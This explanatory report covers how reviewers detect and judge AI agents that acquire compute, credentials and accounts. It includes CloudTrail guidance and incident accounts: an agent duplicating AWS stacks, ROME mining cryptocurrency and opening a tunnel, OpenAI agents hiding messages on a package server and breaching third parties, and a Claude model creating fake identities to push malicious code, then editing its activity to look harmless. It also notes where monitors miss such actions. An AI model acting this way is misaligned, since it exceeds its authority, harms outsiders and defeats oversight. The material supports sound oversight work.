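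Reviewers should read the written limits and the log before they read the agent's explanation. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis in which researchers at Oxford and the safety non-profit SaferAI found that reviewers of agent-written code tend to accept the agent's stated intent. A reviewer who first learned of a purchase from the agent's summary of why it was necessary would probably accept that reason too.

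The reviewer also needs the authority to stop a run. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to agents using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's new rules set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most severe alerts, the responding teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default is sensible in a test because it does little harm. AISI's evaluators ended all their runs within an hour of their own alert.

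### How far the action went

A five-step scale gives reviewers a common way to record how far an agent got.

| Step | Evidence that places an action here |
|---|---|
| 1. Mentioning a resource | The agent names it in its reasoning, plan or messages, with no related tool call |
| 2. Looking for one | The agent reads prices, lists machine sizes, checks a quota or searches for providers, but submits nothing |
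| 3. Attempting to obtain it | The agent sends a request that would have delivered the resource if it had worked, such as a sign-up form, launch command or payment |
| 4. Obtaining it | The provider's record shows that the resource exists, and the agent can use it |
| 5. Using it beyond the task | The agent uses the resource for something the task doesn't explain, far out of proportion to the task, or after the task has ended |

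The reviewer assigns the highest step that the evidence supports and notes the earlier ones. A mention alone breaks no rule, and *ScopeBench* ignores private reasoning that leads to no action. A mention is still worth recording because it can show when the idea first came up. The absence of a mention shows very little, since AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their written reasoning.

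One *ScopeBench* task shows the difference between looking and attempting. An agent has to check whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted ticket, and its instructions forbid changing who owns the ticket. The site's documentation reveals an internal function that reassigns tickets. Some agents found the function and stopped, so they only looked. An agent that calls the function has made an attempt, whatever the server's response.

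Credentials are an exception because reading one is enough to obtain it. An agent that opens a file containing a payment key has a copy of it, even if the agent was only exploring. Qu, Zhang and colleagues account for this in their definition of overstepping, which normally requires the agent to change something but also covers unauthorised reading from a fixed list of sensitive locations.

An agent has obtained a resource, rather than only attempted to, if it can use what the provider delivered. Zhu and Wang propose a control system that quarantines each new resource, checks what it can actually do, and only then activates it for the agent. A quarantined instance would count as an attempt on the five-step scale, though the provider may already have charged for it.

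*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, offers some practical criteria for identifying resource use out of proportion to the task. Its judge looks for signs such as too many processes, repeated identical commands that keep failing, and heavy computing for a simple task. Many of these signs suggest that the agent is stuck, so a reviewer should note whether the extra use served some other purpose or was waste.

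AISI's incident includes a clearer case of the top step. Agents created accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and one agent left instructions for reusing them. Agents in other runs found the instructions and used the accounts.

The scale measures how far an action went, not how serious it was. An authorised purchase reaches step 4 and needs no response, but an unauthorised attempt that failed at step 3 may need a thorough investigation.

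### Four questions about an action

To judge how serious an action was, a reviewer can ask:

1. Was it authorised?
2. Did the task need it?
3. Who controls the resource afterwards?
4. Did the agent report it?

Whether an action was authorised depends on the written limits, not on whether the request succeeded. Kanchi compares this to an engineer who has access to every system and restarts another team's service without being asked. The company would still record an unauthorised change, even though nothing blocked the engineer.

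Agents can also misuse a channel they are authorised to use. In Kanchi's second environment, two agents each had a security incident to resolve and competed for one escalation slot, which went to the incident with the higher severity rating. Both defences Kanchi tested blocked every action on the other agent's incident, but neither detected an agent that exaggerated the severity of its own. If an agent obtained compute through a priority request, the reviewer should therefore check whether its reasons were true.

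The events just before the action, such as an out-of-memory error or a refused quota request, usually show whether the task needed the resource. The reviewer can then compare what the agent took with the smallest resource that would have been enough.

Control matters most if the concern is an agent running independently. The reviewer should find out who can log in, who pays, who can shut the resource down, and whether it expires by itself. A principal can terminate an instance in its own cloud account within minutes, but it has to ask the provider for help with an account whose password only the agent has. Zhu and Wang note that a credential can keep working after a refund. When OpenAI cleaned up its package server in July, its staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

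An agent's report should count in its favour only if the agent volunteered it and it matches the log. The models that AISI caught cheating did not reliably admit to it, and those that did often said the action was allowed. They may have misunderstood the rules, so a missing or mistaken report does not prove concealment. A report is most useful when the agent makes it before acting, as a request for approval.

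### Three invented cases

Suppose a principal asks a coding agent to build a program on a 4-processor instance that costs $0.20 an hour. The build runs out of memory, so the agent launches a 32-processor instance at $1.60 an hour. The job takes one hour instead of the expected six and costs $1.60 instead of $1.20.

The agent has reached step 4. The larger instance was unauthorised because the principal named a size. A limit of five dollars with no stated size would have covered it. The memory error shows that the agent needed a larger machine, but perhaps not one eight times as large. The overstep is minor if the instance is in the principal's account, the agent shuts it down afterwards and its summary mentions the change. In that case, the principal can fix the problem by setting a clearer limit. If the agent leaves the instance running from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 63 hours,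 the bill rises by roughly 100 dollars and the action reaches step 5. The reviewer should also check whether the new instance came with a broader role than the one the principal specified.

In the second case, an agent comparing two data services for its principal opens a free trial of one. A spending monitor won't detect this because no money moves, but the agent has still obtained an account and probably accepted terms on its principal's behalf. If the written limits don't mention accounts, the verdict depends on the default the evaluator chose before the run.

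It is doubtful that the agent needed the trial if the public documentation could have answered the principal's questions. The principal's control over the trial depends largely on which email address the agent used to sign up. The principal can easily find and close a trial under their own address, but if the agent created an address for itself, it has an account the principal may not know about. A reviewer would find such an account more concerning than the larger instance, even though the trial is free.

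Good behaviour in other tests may not carry over to acquiring resources. Two newer Claude models never acted on the other agent's resources in 100 of Kanchi's episodes, but their stated reasons were mostly about harm rather than the limits of their assignment. Opening a free trial has no obvious victim, so the same models might be less careful about it.

The third agent has instructions to acquire compute, as in AISI's RepliBench tasks. It signs up with a simulated provider and starts an instance. This also reaches step 4, but acquiring compute was the assigned task, and the evaluator authorised the action and controls the simulated account. The reviewer should close the alert and record the result as evidence of capability.

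The instruction doesn't cover every way of getting compute. If the simulated sign-up page fails and the agent opens an account with a real cloud company, it has gone beyond the authorised task, although its goal hasn't changed. AISI switched on internet access in its July test so that agents could download tools, and did not expect them to use it to approach real people. For a test like this, the written limits should name the permitted providers, and the network should block the others.

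### When the task needs the resource

One objection is that an agent which needed a resource for its assigned task was only doing its job, so the action was harmless. This is partly right, because no principal can list everything a task requires, and someone who assigns a job usually accepts the ordinary means of doing it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues allow for this by treating an action as authorised if the prompt permits it explicitly or implicitly. In the shortcut experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, almost every shortcut served the task. It would be a mistake to treat each of these cases as an attempt to escape control.

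Whether an action is permitted is a separate question from whether it is useful. In the competitive version of Kanchi's first environment, an agent's reward depended on the difference between its own score and the other agent's. Cutting the other agent's score from 100 to 0 added 50 points to the reward, so interfering was a rational way to pursue the assigned goal, even though the delegation record assigned those resources to the other agent. A permitted action may also be useless, as when an agent with authority to rent ten machines rents all ten and leaves nine idle.

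Need is also a poor limit on what an agent may acquire, because almost any computing job would finish sooner with more machines, and an impossible task can make every additional resource seem necessary. If need were enough to excuse an action, agents would have the most freedom on the hardest tasks, which are the ones where OpenAI's agents were most likely to go out of bounds.

An action that a task requires can still harm other people. AISI's agent was trying to solve its assigned challenge when it invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who had no part in the test, into approving malicious code. A principal can let an agent spend the principal's own money, but not use a stranger's account, however much the task would benefit.

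An agent's need for compute matters when reviewers explain the action and choose a response. It can indicate what the principal would probably have approved, and it may point to a practical fix, such as a larger quota, faster approvals or a task that the agent can complete. AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. Reviewers can similarly conclude from the log that an agent took compute without authority, while treating its need for that compute as a reason to doubt that it was preparing to run on its own.

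## Launching, renting and diverting compute

An evaluator can check a complete log of an agent's actions against limits written in advance, but someone investigating an agent in ordinary use has only the records its actions left. Those records depend on how the agent got its compute. Only launching a new instance reliably produces a provisioning event, the audit log entry that marks the creation of a resource.

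| How the agent gets compute | Is there a provisioning event? | Who pays | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches a new instance | Yes, in the log of the account it used | The owner of that account | Audit log, then billing data |
| Diverts a machine already running | No | The usual payer, often with little change in the bill | Network traffic, and records of what the machine was running |
| Borrows someone else's running machine | Usually not | The machine's owner | The owner's usage and network logs |

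### From credential to bill

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out instances through a service called EC2. When an agent launches a GPU instance there, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The agent presents a credential, usually an access key. Some keys last until somebody cancels them, and others expire within hours.
2. It sends EC2 a request called RunInstances, which gives the type of machine, the number wanted and the disk image to load.
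3. AWS checks that the credential permits the request and that the account has enough quota, which is its cap on machines of that kind. If either check fails, AWS refuses the request.
4. EC2 returns an identifier for each new instance and begins to start it.
5. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records the request and the response.
6. AWS meters the instance while it runs, adds the cost to the account's billing data and later charges the card.

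AWS often allows a new account little or no quota for large GPU machines, so an agent may have to request an increase before it can launch one. An unexplained request can be an early sign that an agent is acquiring compute on its own, and it is worth asking about even if no launch follows.

The records appear at very different speeds.

| Record | When it appears |
|---|---|
| EC2's response to the agent | Within seconds |
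| CloudTrail entry | Within minutes |
| Cost in the billing data | Up to 24 hours later |
| Budget alert | After the next budget update, typically 8 to 12 hours after the last one |
| Card charge | Usually monthly, sometimes sooner |

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) concludes that teams catch an agent while it is acting if they set alerts on launches, but only at invoice time if they set alerts on spending. The delay comes from billing, not from a fault in the alerting tool. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, which sells controls for agents, quotes Amazon's explanation that a resource is billed some time after it is used. Amazon also warns that costs may keep rising after the alert arrives.

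### Reading a launch record

According to AWS, CloudTrail logs every EC2 request of this kind by default, so account owners do not have to turn on logging before an incident. The console keeps 90 days of history. To keep records longer, owners have to set up a "trail", which copies the log into storage.

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines the fields. These are the most useful ones for judging a launch:

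| Field | What it holds | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| userIdentity | The account, the user or role, and the access key | Which agent or person held this key? |
| eventTime | The time of the request, in UTC | What was the agent doing just before? |
| awsRegion | The location of the data centres | Does the principal normally use this region? |
| requestParameters | Machine type, number requested, disk image | Does the size fit the task? |
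| responseElements | The identifier and state of each instance | How many machines actually started? |
| sourceIPAddress | Where the request came from | Is this a machine the principal runs? |
| errorCode | The reason for a failure, if there was one | Was this a refused attempt? |

The access key's prefix shows whether the credential will expire on its own. Temporary AWS keys begin with ASIA, like the one in the launch record in KodeKloud's *Demo CloudTrail*, a training exercise. Long-lived keys begin with AKIA and work until somebody cancels them.

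The machine type shows whether the agent got GPUs. On AWS, types whose names begin with p or g generally have them. A g later in the name doesn't indicate a GPU. An m8g machine, for example, has an ordinary processor that Amazon designed.

A single RunInstances request can launch many machines. The caller gives a minimum and a maximum, and EC2 may start any number between them, so a reviewer should count the instance identifiers in the response rather than the log entries. The identifiers can also be used to follow one instance through several services. In one example from AWS, the identifier in the launch record also appears in the records of the machine's encrypted disk.

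An alert that matches only RunInstances would miss an agent starting a stopped machine, because AWS logs that as StartInstances. In AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples*, a user named Mateo starts two stopped instances, and the record includes his access key, the region, the source address and each instance's change from "stopped" to "pending". An agent that found a stopped GPU machine in its principal's account could do the same, and the principal would start paying for it again.

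An agent can also launch compute indirectly through CloudFormation, another AWS service, which creates all the resources described in a template. The log then contains a CreateStack event as well as the launches, but the launches may list CloudFormation as the source instead of the agent's address. A reviewer who filters for the agent's address would miss those launches.

On the five-step scale, a RunInstances entry with an error code counts as an attempt, while one that lists instance identifiers means the agent has probably obtained the resource.

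Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an attacker's agent that spent two weeks in late 2026 looking for cloud credentials at Perplexity, an AI search company. The attacker wanted to use them on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts AI models. CloudTrail logged 3,681 failed lookups of more than 3,300 different file names in 14 hours, and the agent opened no private file. A person had set this agent's goal, but an agent acquiring resources on its own would leave the same kind of log entries.

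CloudTrail can also raise an alert when the rate of requests is unusual. In Amazon's example, one type of request jumps from an average of about 84 a minute to 669. These alerts are good for detecting an agent stuck in a loop, but poor for detecting a single launch of a very expensive machine, because it barely changes the rate.

None of these fields shows whether the principal approved the launch.

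### New machines: the DN42 agent

On 9 May 2026 an agent asked to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces its first message. The agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire. It also said that its instructions did not let it write code in repositories, and asked whether an administrator could do that part.

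The agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. According to InfoQ, it decided the scan needed five m8g.12xlarge instances with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers (which spread traffic across machines) and other services. DN42 members thought a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The agent then applied its CloudFormation template repeatedly, duplicating the whole set each time.

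The operator noticed about a day later, when charges appeared on a credit card, and stopped the agent. The bill was $6,531.30, which AWS later cut to $1,894.

Kelly cautions that all of this rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements. The operator also asked DN42 members for donations towards the bill, and one member had suspected a scam from the agent's first message. No outside party has published the CloudTrail log, which would show what the agent launched and when.

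The size of the bill is at least consistent with the operator's explanation. Five machines would have had to cost about $54 an hour each to reach $6,531 in 24 hours, but a machine of that size rents for a few dollars an hour. Most of the money must have gone on something else, such as the duplicated sets or outbound traffic, which AWS bills separately.

This was a delegated purchase that went badly wrong. The operator supplied the key and assigned the job, and could delete everything the agent created because it was all in the operator's account. The incident reaches the top of the five-step scale because the machines were far out of proportion to the task, but it is weak evidence of an agent trying to run on its own. The agent followed the one restriction it mentioned, on writing code, which suggests that a clear limit on machines might have helped too.

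### Limits that act before the bill

At DN42's average rate of about $270 an hour, the agent would have spent about $45 by the time of an alert ten minutes after launch, and more than $3,200 by the time of a budget alert 12 hours after. The most useful defences therefore act when the agent requests compute, before it spends anything.

InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own account within the company's AWS organisation. The company can then apply a service control policy, which blocks certain requests even if the account's credentials allow them, without affecting anyone else's work. The log is also easier to read, because any launch in that account probably came from the agent.

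An agent that only needs to read data should have credentials that don't allow it to start machines. Temporary keys are better than permanent ones, but they don't limit how much an agent can spend before they expire. The DN42 agent's key was due to expire within about a week, and a full week at the same rate of spending would have cost more than $45,000. The operator later promised to restart the agent with a restricted key and a cap on scanning speed, but Kelly found no evidence that this happened.

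Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whose advice InfoQ reports, suggests blocking expensive machine types because an agent limited to small instances can do less damage. This works only if the account also has a low quota for the total number of instances, since an agent that reapplies a template forty times can spend a lot on small machines.

**Alerts on launches.** InfoQ recommends that teams set alerts on RunInstances, CreateStack and calls to hosted models before they issue the agent's first credential. StartInstances belongs on that list too. AWS re:Post, Amazon's support site, provides ready-made searches that list every RunInstances request with the user and time. Teams can use these to check for launches made before the alerts were set up.

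**Spending limits.** A budget is a useful backstop. AWS can withdraw permission to create more resources when spending exceeds the budget, but this response relies on delayed billing data.

Kelly points out that none of the fixed caps takes account of what a particular run has already spent or can refer a borderline request to a person. Kelly has a commercial interest in this argument, because Waxell's product checks each of an agent's tool calls before it goes ahead, but the argument is fair. Kelly concedes that such a checkpoint is useful only if the agent holds no cloud credentials of its own.

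### Diverted machines: ROME

These defences would have done little against ROME, an experimental agent model that a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on the model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn coins.

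The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and executing code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic.

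The agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that the team had already provisioned for training. It also opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud instance to an outside address, through which someone outside could have reached the machine. Rules that screen only incoming traffic do not stop such a tunnel, because the connection starts from the inside. According to the paper, no task prompt asked for mining or a tunnel, and the tasks did not need them.

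The match between the firewall's records and the agent's logs is good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic. The reason for those actions is less certain. The team call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, but mining does not obviously help an agent finish a programming task. They do not report how much GPU time was lost, how many coins were mined, or who controlled the wallet that would have received them. The case would be much more serious if the agent controlled the wallet than if the wallet belonged to a stranger whose mining program the agent had happened to run. It is also unclear from the team's account whether something in the files or software the agent handled had suggested mining.

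An alert on launches would not have fired, because no launch took place. The bill would have helped little either, because a cloud company generally charges for a GPU instance by the hour, whatever the GPUs are doing. If an agent diverts 5% of a cluster's capacity, a training job that should take 100 hours takes about 105, and a delay like that has many innocent explanations.

The records that can expose diversion are about the machine's activity:

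- **Outbound traffic.** The firewall raised the alarm for ROME, and a sandbox that blocks all destinations except an approved list would both stop most such connections and record the attempts.
- **GPU use by process.** Whoever runs the cluster can compare the programs using its GPUs with the jobs it has scheduled. A busy GPU with no matching job needs an explanation.
- **Times for each run.** The team could identify the agent only because the firewall and the training system both kept times that they could compare.

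Records of tool calls can miss an agent's diversion of compute. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers a check that compares the target of each tool call with a list of permitted targets. The check could have flagged ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records the destination, but would have missed it if the agent had opened it inside a shell command, where the tool's record need not name a destination. The same applies to ROME's GPU use.

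The same paper points out that a list of approved destinations also has a gap. It would have let through the messages that OpenAI's agents left on their package server, because the agents had permission to use that server. Giving them read-only access could have exposed the messages.

### Borrowed machines: Modal and the exposed accounts

Those agents also used third parties' compute during their break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing for AI work, had put an application online with an endpoint (an address that accepts requests from other software) that let anyone run code without logging in. An agent took over the customer's container (an isolated environment for running a program) and used it as a base.

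Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Axios that the weakness was in the customer's code and that the agent had not compromised Modal's platform (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). OpenAI's technical report gives the same account. It describes the agent sending requests through the container to other companies' services, so those companies would have seen traffic arriving from Modal.

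The agents also found working credentials that people had accidentally left in public. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had accessed four accounts on four services. They relayed traffic and staged files through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. They used the storage account from 9 to 13 July.

If the exposed application started a new sandbox for each request, Modal's systems may have recorded each sandbox's creation, but under the customer's name and among the customer's ordinary use. The customer was in the best position to notice, from unfamiliar source addresses or a rise in usage.

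The companies connected the events by comparing records, because neither company's records alone were enough to show that the two investigations concerned the same agents. Nolan (2026) writes in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the FBI when OpenAI contacted it about its own agents on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the storage account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

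When people steal compute, the theft can go unnoticed for weeks. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers used a stolen key belonging to METR for three weeks in 2026. METR often runs very large tests, so heavy use looked normal. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and it could not then set a spending limit on the key.

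A company with a small cloud bill is not necessarily safer. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and spent $14,000 in one day on calls to Claude models through Bedrock, and the agency still learned of the theft from the charge. The attackers did not need to launch any machines, because Amazon already had the models running. CloudTrail logs calls to hosted models as InvokeModel, but someone watching only for new machines would miss them.

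The owner of a machine or API key is in the best position to prevent or detect its unauthorized use. Any endpoint that runs code should require a login. Each key should have its own spending limit and permit only the models or services its user needs, and the owner should cancel a key as soon as it appears in public. Setting usage alerts for each service also helps, since a sudden jump in one service can be hard to notice in a large total.

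The company running the agent has the different task of controlling traffic out of the agent's sandbox. Its network logs may show the connection to the borrowed machine, which will not appear on the company's cloud bill.

### When one incident leaves several kinds of record

The categories can overlap within a single incident. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation obtained credentials for OpenAI's own cloud services and used them to create public load balancers, which could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. This was provisioning in the ordinary sense, since the load balancers were new resources, created in an account that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI has since added controls to prevent agents from creating internet-facing load balancers.

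Agents also created new pods, which are groups of containers that a cluster runs on machines it already has. OpenAI's staff shut down six of them on 20 July. If the cluster has room, a new pod adds a workload without starting an instance, so there is no EC2 launch to log. An investigator therefore also has to read the cluster's own audit log.

In an earlier episode, in May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed, and one agent used them to set up a small relay application on Hugging Face's hosting service. This falls between renting and borrowing compute. Hugging Face's systems would have recorded the new application, but under the name of a user who had not created it.

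The alert that started OpenAI's investigation on 19 July came from a monitoring tool that had flagged unusual requests involving identities, rather than from a new machine or a bill. Identities are the users, roles and credentials that decide who may do what. CloudTrail logs these requests alongside launches, and Amazon's published examples include creating a user, creating a role and adding someone to an administrators' group. The requests are free, so spending alerts won't catch them. An agent that creates a user for itself may still be able to get into the account after the principal has deleted every instance and cancelled the original key, so anyone who finds an unauthorised launch should search the history of the credential that made it for new users, roles and keys.

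## Opening accounts and passing identity checks

When an agent creates a new user inside a cloud account, that user still belongs to the account's owner. Ownership is less clear when the agent opens an account with another company, because it depends on whose name, email address and card the agent used, and on whether that person agreed.

### What each step of a sign-up proves

Companies ask for different information at sign-up. A code-sharing site may require little more than an email address, while a payment company may require a legal name and date of birth. Requirements at the payment company Stripe vary with the country, the features requested and whether the customer is a person or a company, according to its guide *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*. A fairly complete sign-up has six steps.

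| Step | What passing it proves | What record it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Email code | Someone or something could read that inbox at the time | The address, and when the code went out and came back |
| Phone code | The same, for that phone number | The number, the times and any failed attempts |
| Payment card | The card issuer recognised the card and approved a charge or a test charge | Cardholder's name, last four digits, billing address, the issuer's answer |
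| Terms of service | Somebody, or some program, submitted an acceptance | The version of the terms and the time |
| Identity document | The document looked genuine and matched the details on the form | The result, and often an image of the document |
| Live face check | A face that appeared live matched the photograph on the document | The result, and sometimes images or video |

Only the last two steps link the account to a particular human. The others show that the applicant had access to an inbox, a phone number or a card. Stripe warns in its guide that a contact email alone doesn't establish who owns an account.

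Even an identity check that requires a document and a face establishes only who was present at the time. That person may later hand the account to an agent, or an agent may have paid them to open it. ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* points out that an agent can't repeat the check mid-transaction, because it has no passport or face.

Finishing the form does not always open the account. Stripe tells platforms to look up the account's status rather than treat a completed browser session as proof that a customer is ready. A "pending" status can mean that Stripe is still verifying what the customer submitted, while "rejected" means the platform should stop. A pending application therefore counts only as an attempt on the five-step scale.

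### Why a completed sign-up no longer suggests a human

Until recently, a completed sign-up was fair evidence that a person had taken part, because somebody had to read the confirmation email, answer the phone, own a payment card and find the right buttons on an unfamiliar page. The agents that the Alignment Research Center tested in 2023 often failed to sign up even with ordinary email providers.

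Agents have since become much better at filling in forms. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six providers of network services. It also got through four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Document and face checks may still be harder, since no model passed even a simple KYC check in the institute's 2025 benchmark, but many services don't require them.

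Companies now also want agents as customers and have built ways for them to sign up. Stripe reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* (Banna) that agents make 70% of the requests for API resources that reach it through its command-line tool. This figure doesn't count new accounts, and Stripe has a product to sell to these users, but it suggests that software developers now routinely let agents deal with outside companies. Someone reviewing an alert should therefore treat an agent's involvement in a sign-up as ordinary and check whether anyone authorised it.

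### The Cloudflare and Stripe protocol

On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and applications, announced a protocol for agents to open accounts on their principals' behalf. It had designed the protocol with Stripe, whose Stripe Projects service was the first to use it. As Cloudflare (2026) describes it, the process runs as follows:

1. The principal signs in to Stripe and starts a project.
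2. The agent requests a catalogue of available services and picks one that suits its task. The principal doesn't need to have heard of the provider.
3. Stripe vouches for the principal's identity to Cloudflare.
4. If the principal's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the principal gets a request to grant access to it. If not, Cloudflare creates an account automatically.
5. Cloudflare issues an API token, a credential that the agent includes in its later requests. Stripe's software stores the token where the agent can use it.
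6. When the agent orders a paid service, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token. Cloudflare can charge the principal with it, and the agent never sees the card number.

The agent can then buy a domain name and put an application online. By default it can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

A human has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service. Cloudflare says the process otherwise requires no human steps, although the agent will ask for a payment method if the principal has not added one. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that still need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code.

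Principals can give much of this consent long before the agent acts. Stripe suggests in its documentation that they sign in, link their provider accounts and add a payment method before starting the agent, so that browser windows don't interrupt it. A linked account stays authorised until somebody removes it, so an agent could order a new database weeks later without further action from its principal.

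A record of accepted terms is weak evidence for a similar reason. Under Stripe's (2026) developer terms for the service, a customer who decides to provision something accepts the provider's own terms by doing so, and the customer is bound by what its agent does. The record therefore doesn't prove that a person read the terms on the date of acceptance.

Stripe also applies the spending limit to each provider separately, even when the principal sets what Stripe calls a global limit. The catalogue now has more than 60 providers, so with a monthly limit of $100, an agent that used 60 of them could in principle spend $6,000 a month without exceeding any limit. To cap total spending, a principal has to set a limit for each provider and make sure the limits add up to the intended total.

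The default spending limit may differ between providers. Kernel, which rents out web browsers for agents to control, tells its users that the monthly limit is often $50 and that any charge above it will fail. Its Start-Up plan costs $200 a month, so if an agent tried to upgrade without asking, the charge would probably fail. A failed charge is worth an alert because it may be the first sign that the agent tried to buy more than its principal had allowed. Free plans don't count toward a spending limit, however many an agent opens.

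Cloudflare's own demonstration shows that the protocol can't check whether an agent chooses what the user asked for. InfoQ cites a viewer who noticed that the user in the video asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent took superseal.cc. Stripe could correctly confirm the customer's identity, and Cloudflare could correctly charge that customer, even though the domain was wrong.

This route was still unusual among cloud companies in the spring. According to InfoQ, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all required a person to create the account and manage its credentials. An agent that opened an account with one of them would have had to use the ordinary sign-up page, which is a good reason to check who instructed it to do so.

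### Where the evidence is now

In an ordinary sign-up, the provider runs the checks and keeps the results. Under the new protocol Stripe vouches for the customer, and the provider may receive only a name, an email address, a Stripe account identifier and a payment token. An investigator therefore has to consult three sets of records:

- The principal's project folder contains a file that lists the linked providers and the services in use. Stripe recommends keeping this file in version control, which saves each successive version, so its history can show roughly when a service appeared.
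- Stripe has its own list of the customer's projects, and of spending by provider and month.
- The provider knows when the account opened, which credentials it issued and how the agent used them.

An agent that can edit the project folder could also change the file, so the investigator should compare it with Stripe's records.

Cloudflare invites any platform whose users sign in, such as a company that sells a coding agent, to vouch for those users as Stripe does. The provider then relies on how carefully that platform checks them. According to Stripe's guide for platforms, some of them can handle the login themselves, so their users never see Stripe's own login or phone code. Stripe still requires an email code and whatever identity details apply to the customer. Two accounts can therefore look alike in a provider's records even though the people behind them went through different checks,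 and an investigator has to ask the platform what those checks were.

### Whose account is it?

For someone judging an alert, it matters less whether an agent opened the account than whose account it is. There are three main possibilities.

| Type of account | What the provider sees | What shows the difference | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to a verified principal who asked for it | A real customer with a valid way to pay | An approval that is older than the account | The principal |
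| In the principal's name, but not requested | The same | No approval, and an agent's log that shows where the idea came from | The principal, after finding out about it |
| Under an invented identity | A customer who may not exist | A failed check, or the agent's log | Whoever has the password, or the provider |

The provider can't tell whether the principal requested an account, because the name, card and email address are real either way. Only the principal's side has evidence of whether the principal requested it. Stripe's guide describes a good way to record that evidence. Before a platform creates or links anything, or raises a limit, it should get fresh approval from a user with the authority to give it. It should then save the provider, service, price, terms, spending limit, approver's name and the time. If the price or terms change before the platform acts, it should ask again.

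The guide also tells platforms not to let a coding agent call this system directly, so the agent cannot access the approval record. A developer who works from the command line may have no such record, and the prompt may be the only evidence of consent. A request to put a website online reasonably covers opening one hosting account, but it is much harder to read as permission to open an account with a second AI company.

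Stripe's terms make the principal responsible for everything the agent buys, unless Stripe made a technical error. This applies even if the agent exceeded its authority or acted on a hallucination. Responsibility for paying is not evidence that the principal wanted the account, so a reviewer should still record such a purchase as unauthorised.

An unrequested account in the principal's name is usually a minor problem, since Stripe provisions resources in accounts that the customer owns. Closing it properly takes more than Stripe's command for removing a service, which shuts down the resource but leaves any saved credentials on the principal's machine. The provider also stays linked until someone unlinks it. The principal should also try logging in to the account directly. One commenter quoted by InfoQ recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to create accounts for its customers at Sentry,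 an error-tracking service, and that customers could reach them only through Fly.io.

Unrequested email and phone accounts deserve a closer look than some others because other companies ask for an email address and phone number at sign-up. Stripe's catalogue includes email and telephone services made for agents, and many customers have good uses for them. If an agent gets these services for a task that involves no messages or calls, the reviewer should search for accounts elsewhere that use the same address or number.

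An invented identity is the most serious of the three, because an agent with real authority to open an account has little reason to use a false name. It can still have an innocent explanation. Software testers routinely create imaginary customers, some evaluations instruct an agent to invent a person, and an agent may be careless, like the one in 2023 that tried to sign up with a placeholder address. A false entry in one field is weak evidence of deception, much weaker than a name, history and writing style that the agent maintains with other people.

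### The fake accounts in the UK test

The clearest public example of invented identities comes from the same tests in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The safeguards Anthropic uses with its general-release models were off.

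The model was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. The instructions mistakenly told it that the intended route was off limits, which made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). The model noticed that a machine in the network contacted GitHub. It then searched GitHub for the project it thought the machine downloaded software from and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

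The agent submitted malicious code to that project and created fake accounts to get it accepted. According to iTnews, one of them posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. The human maintainer rejected it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and, according to AISI, considered continuing under a new identity.

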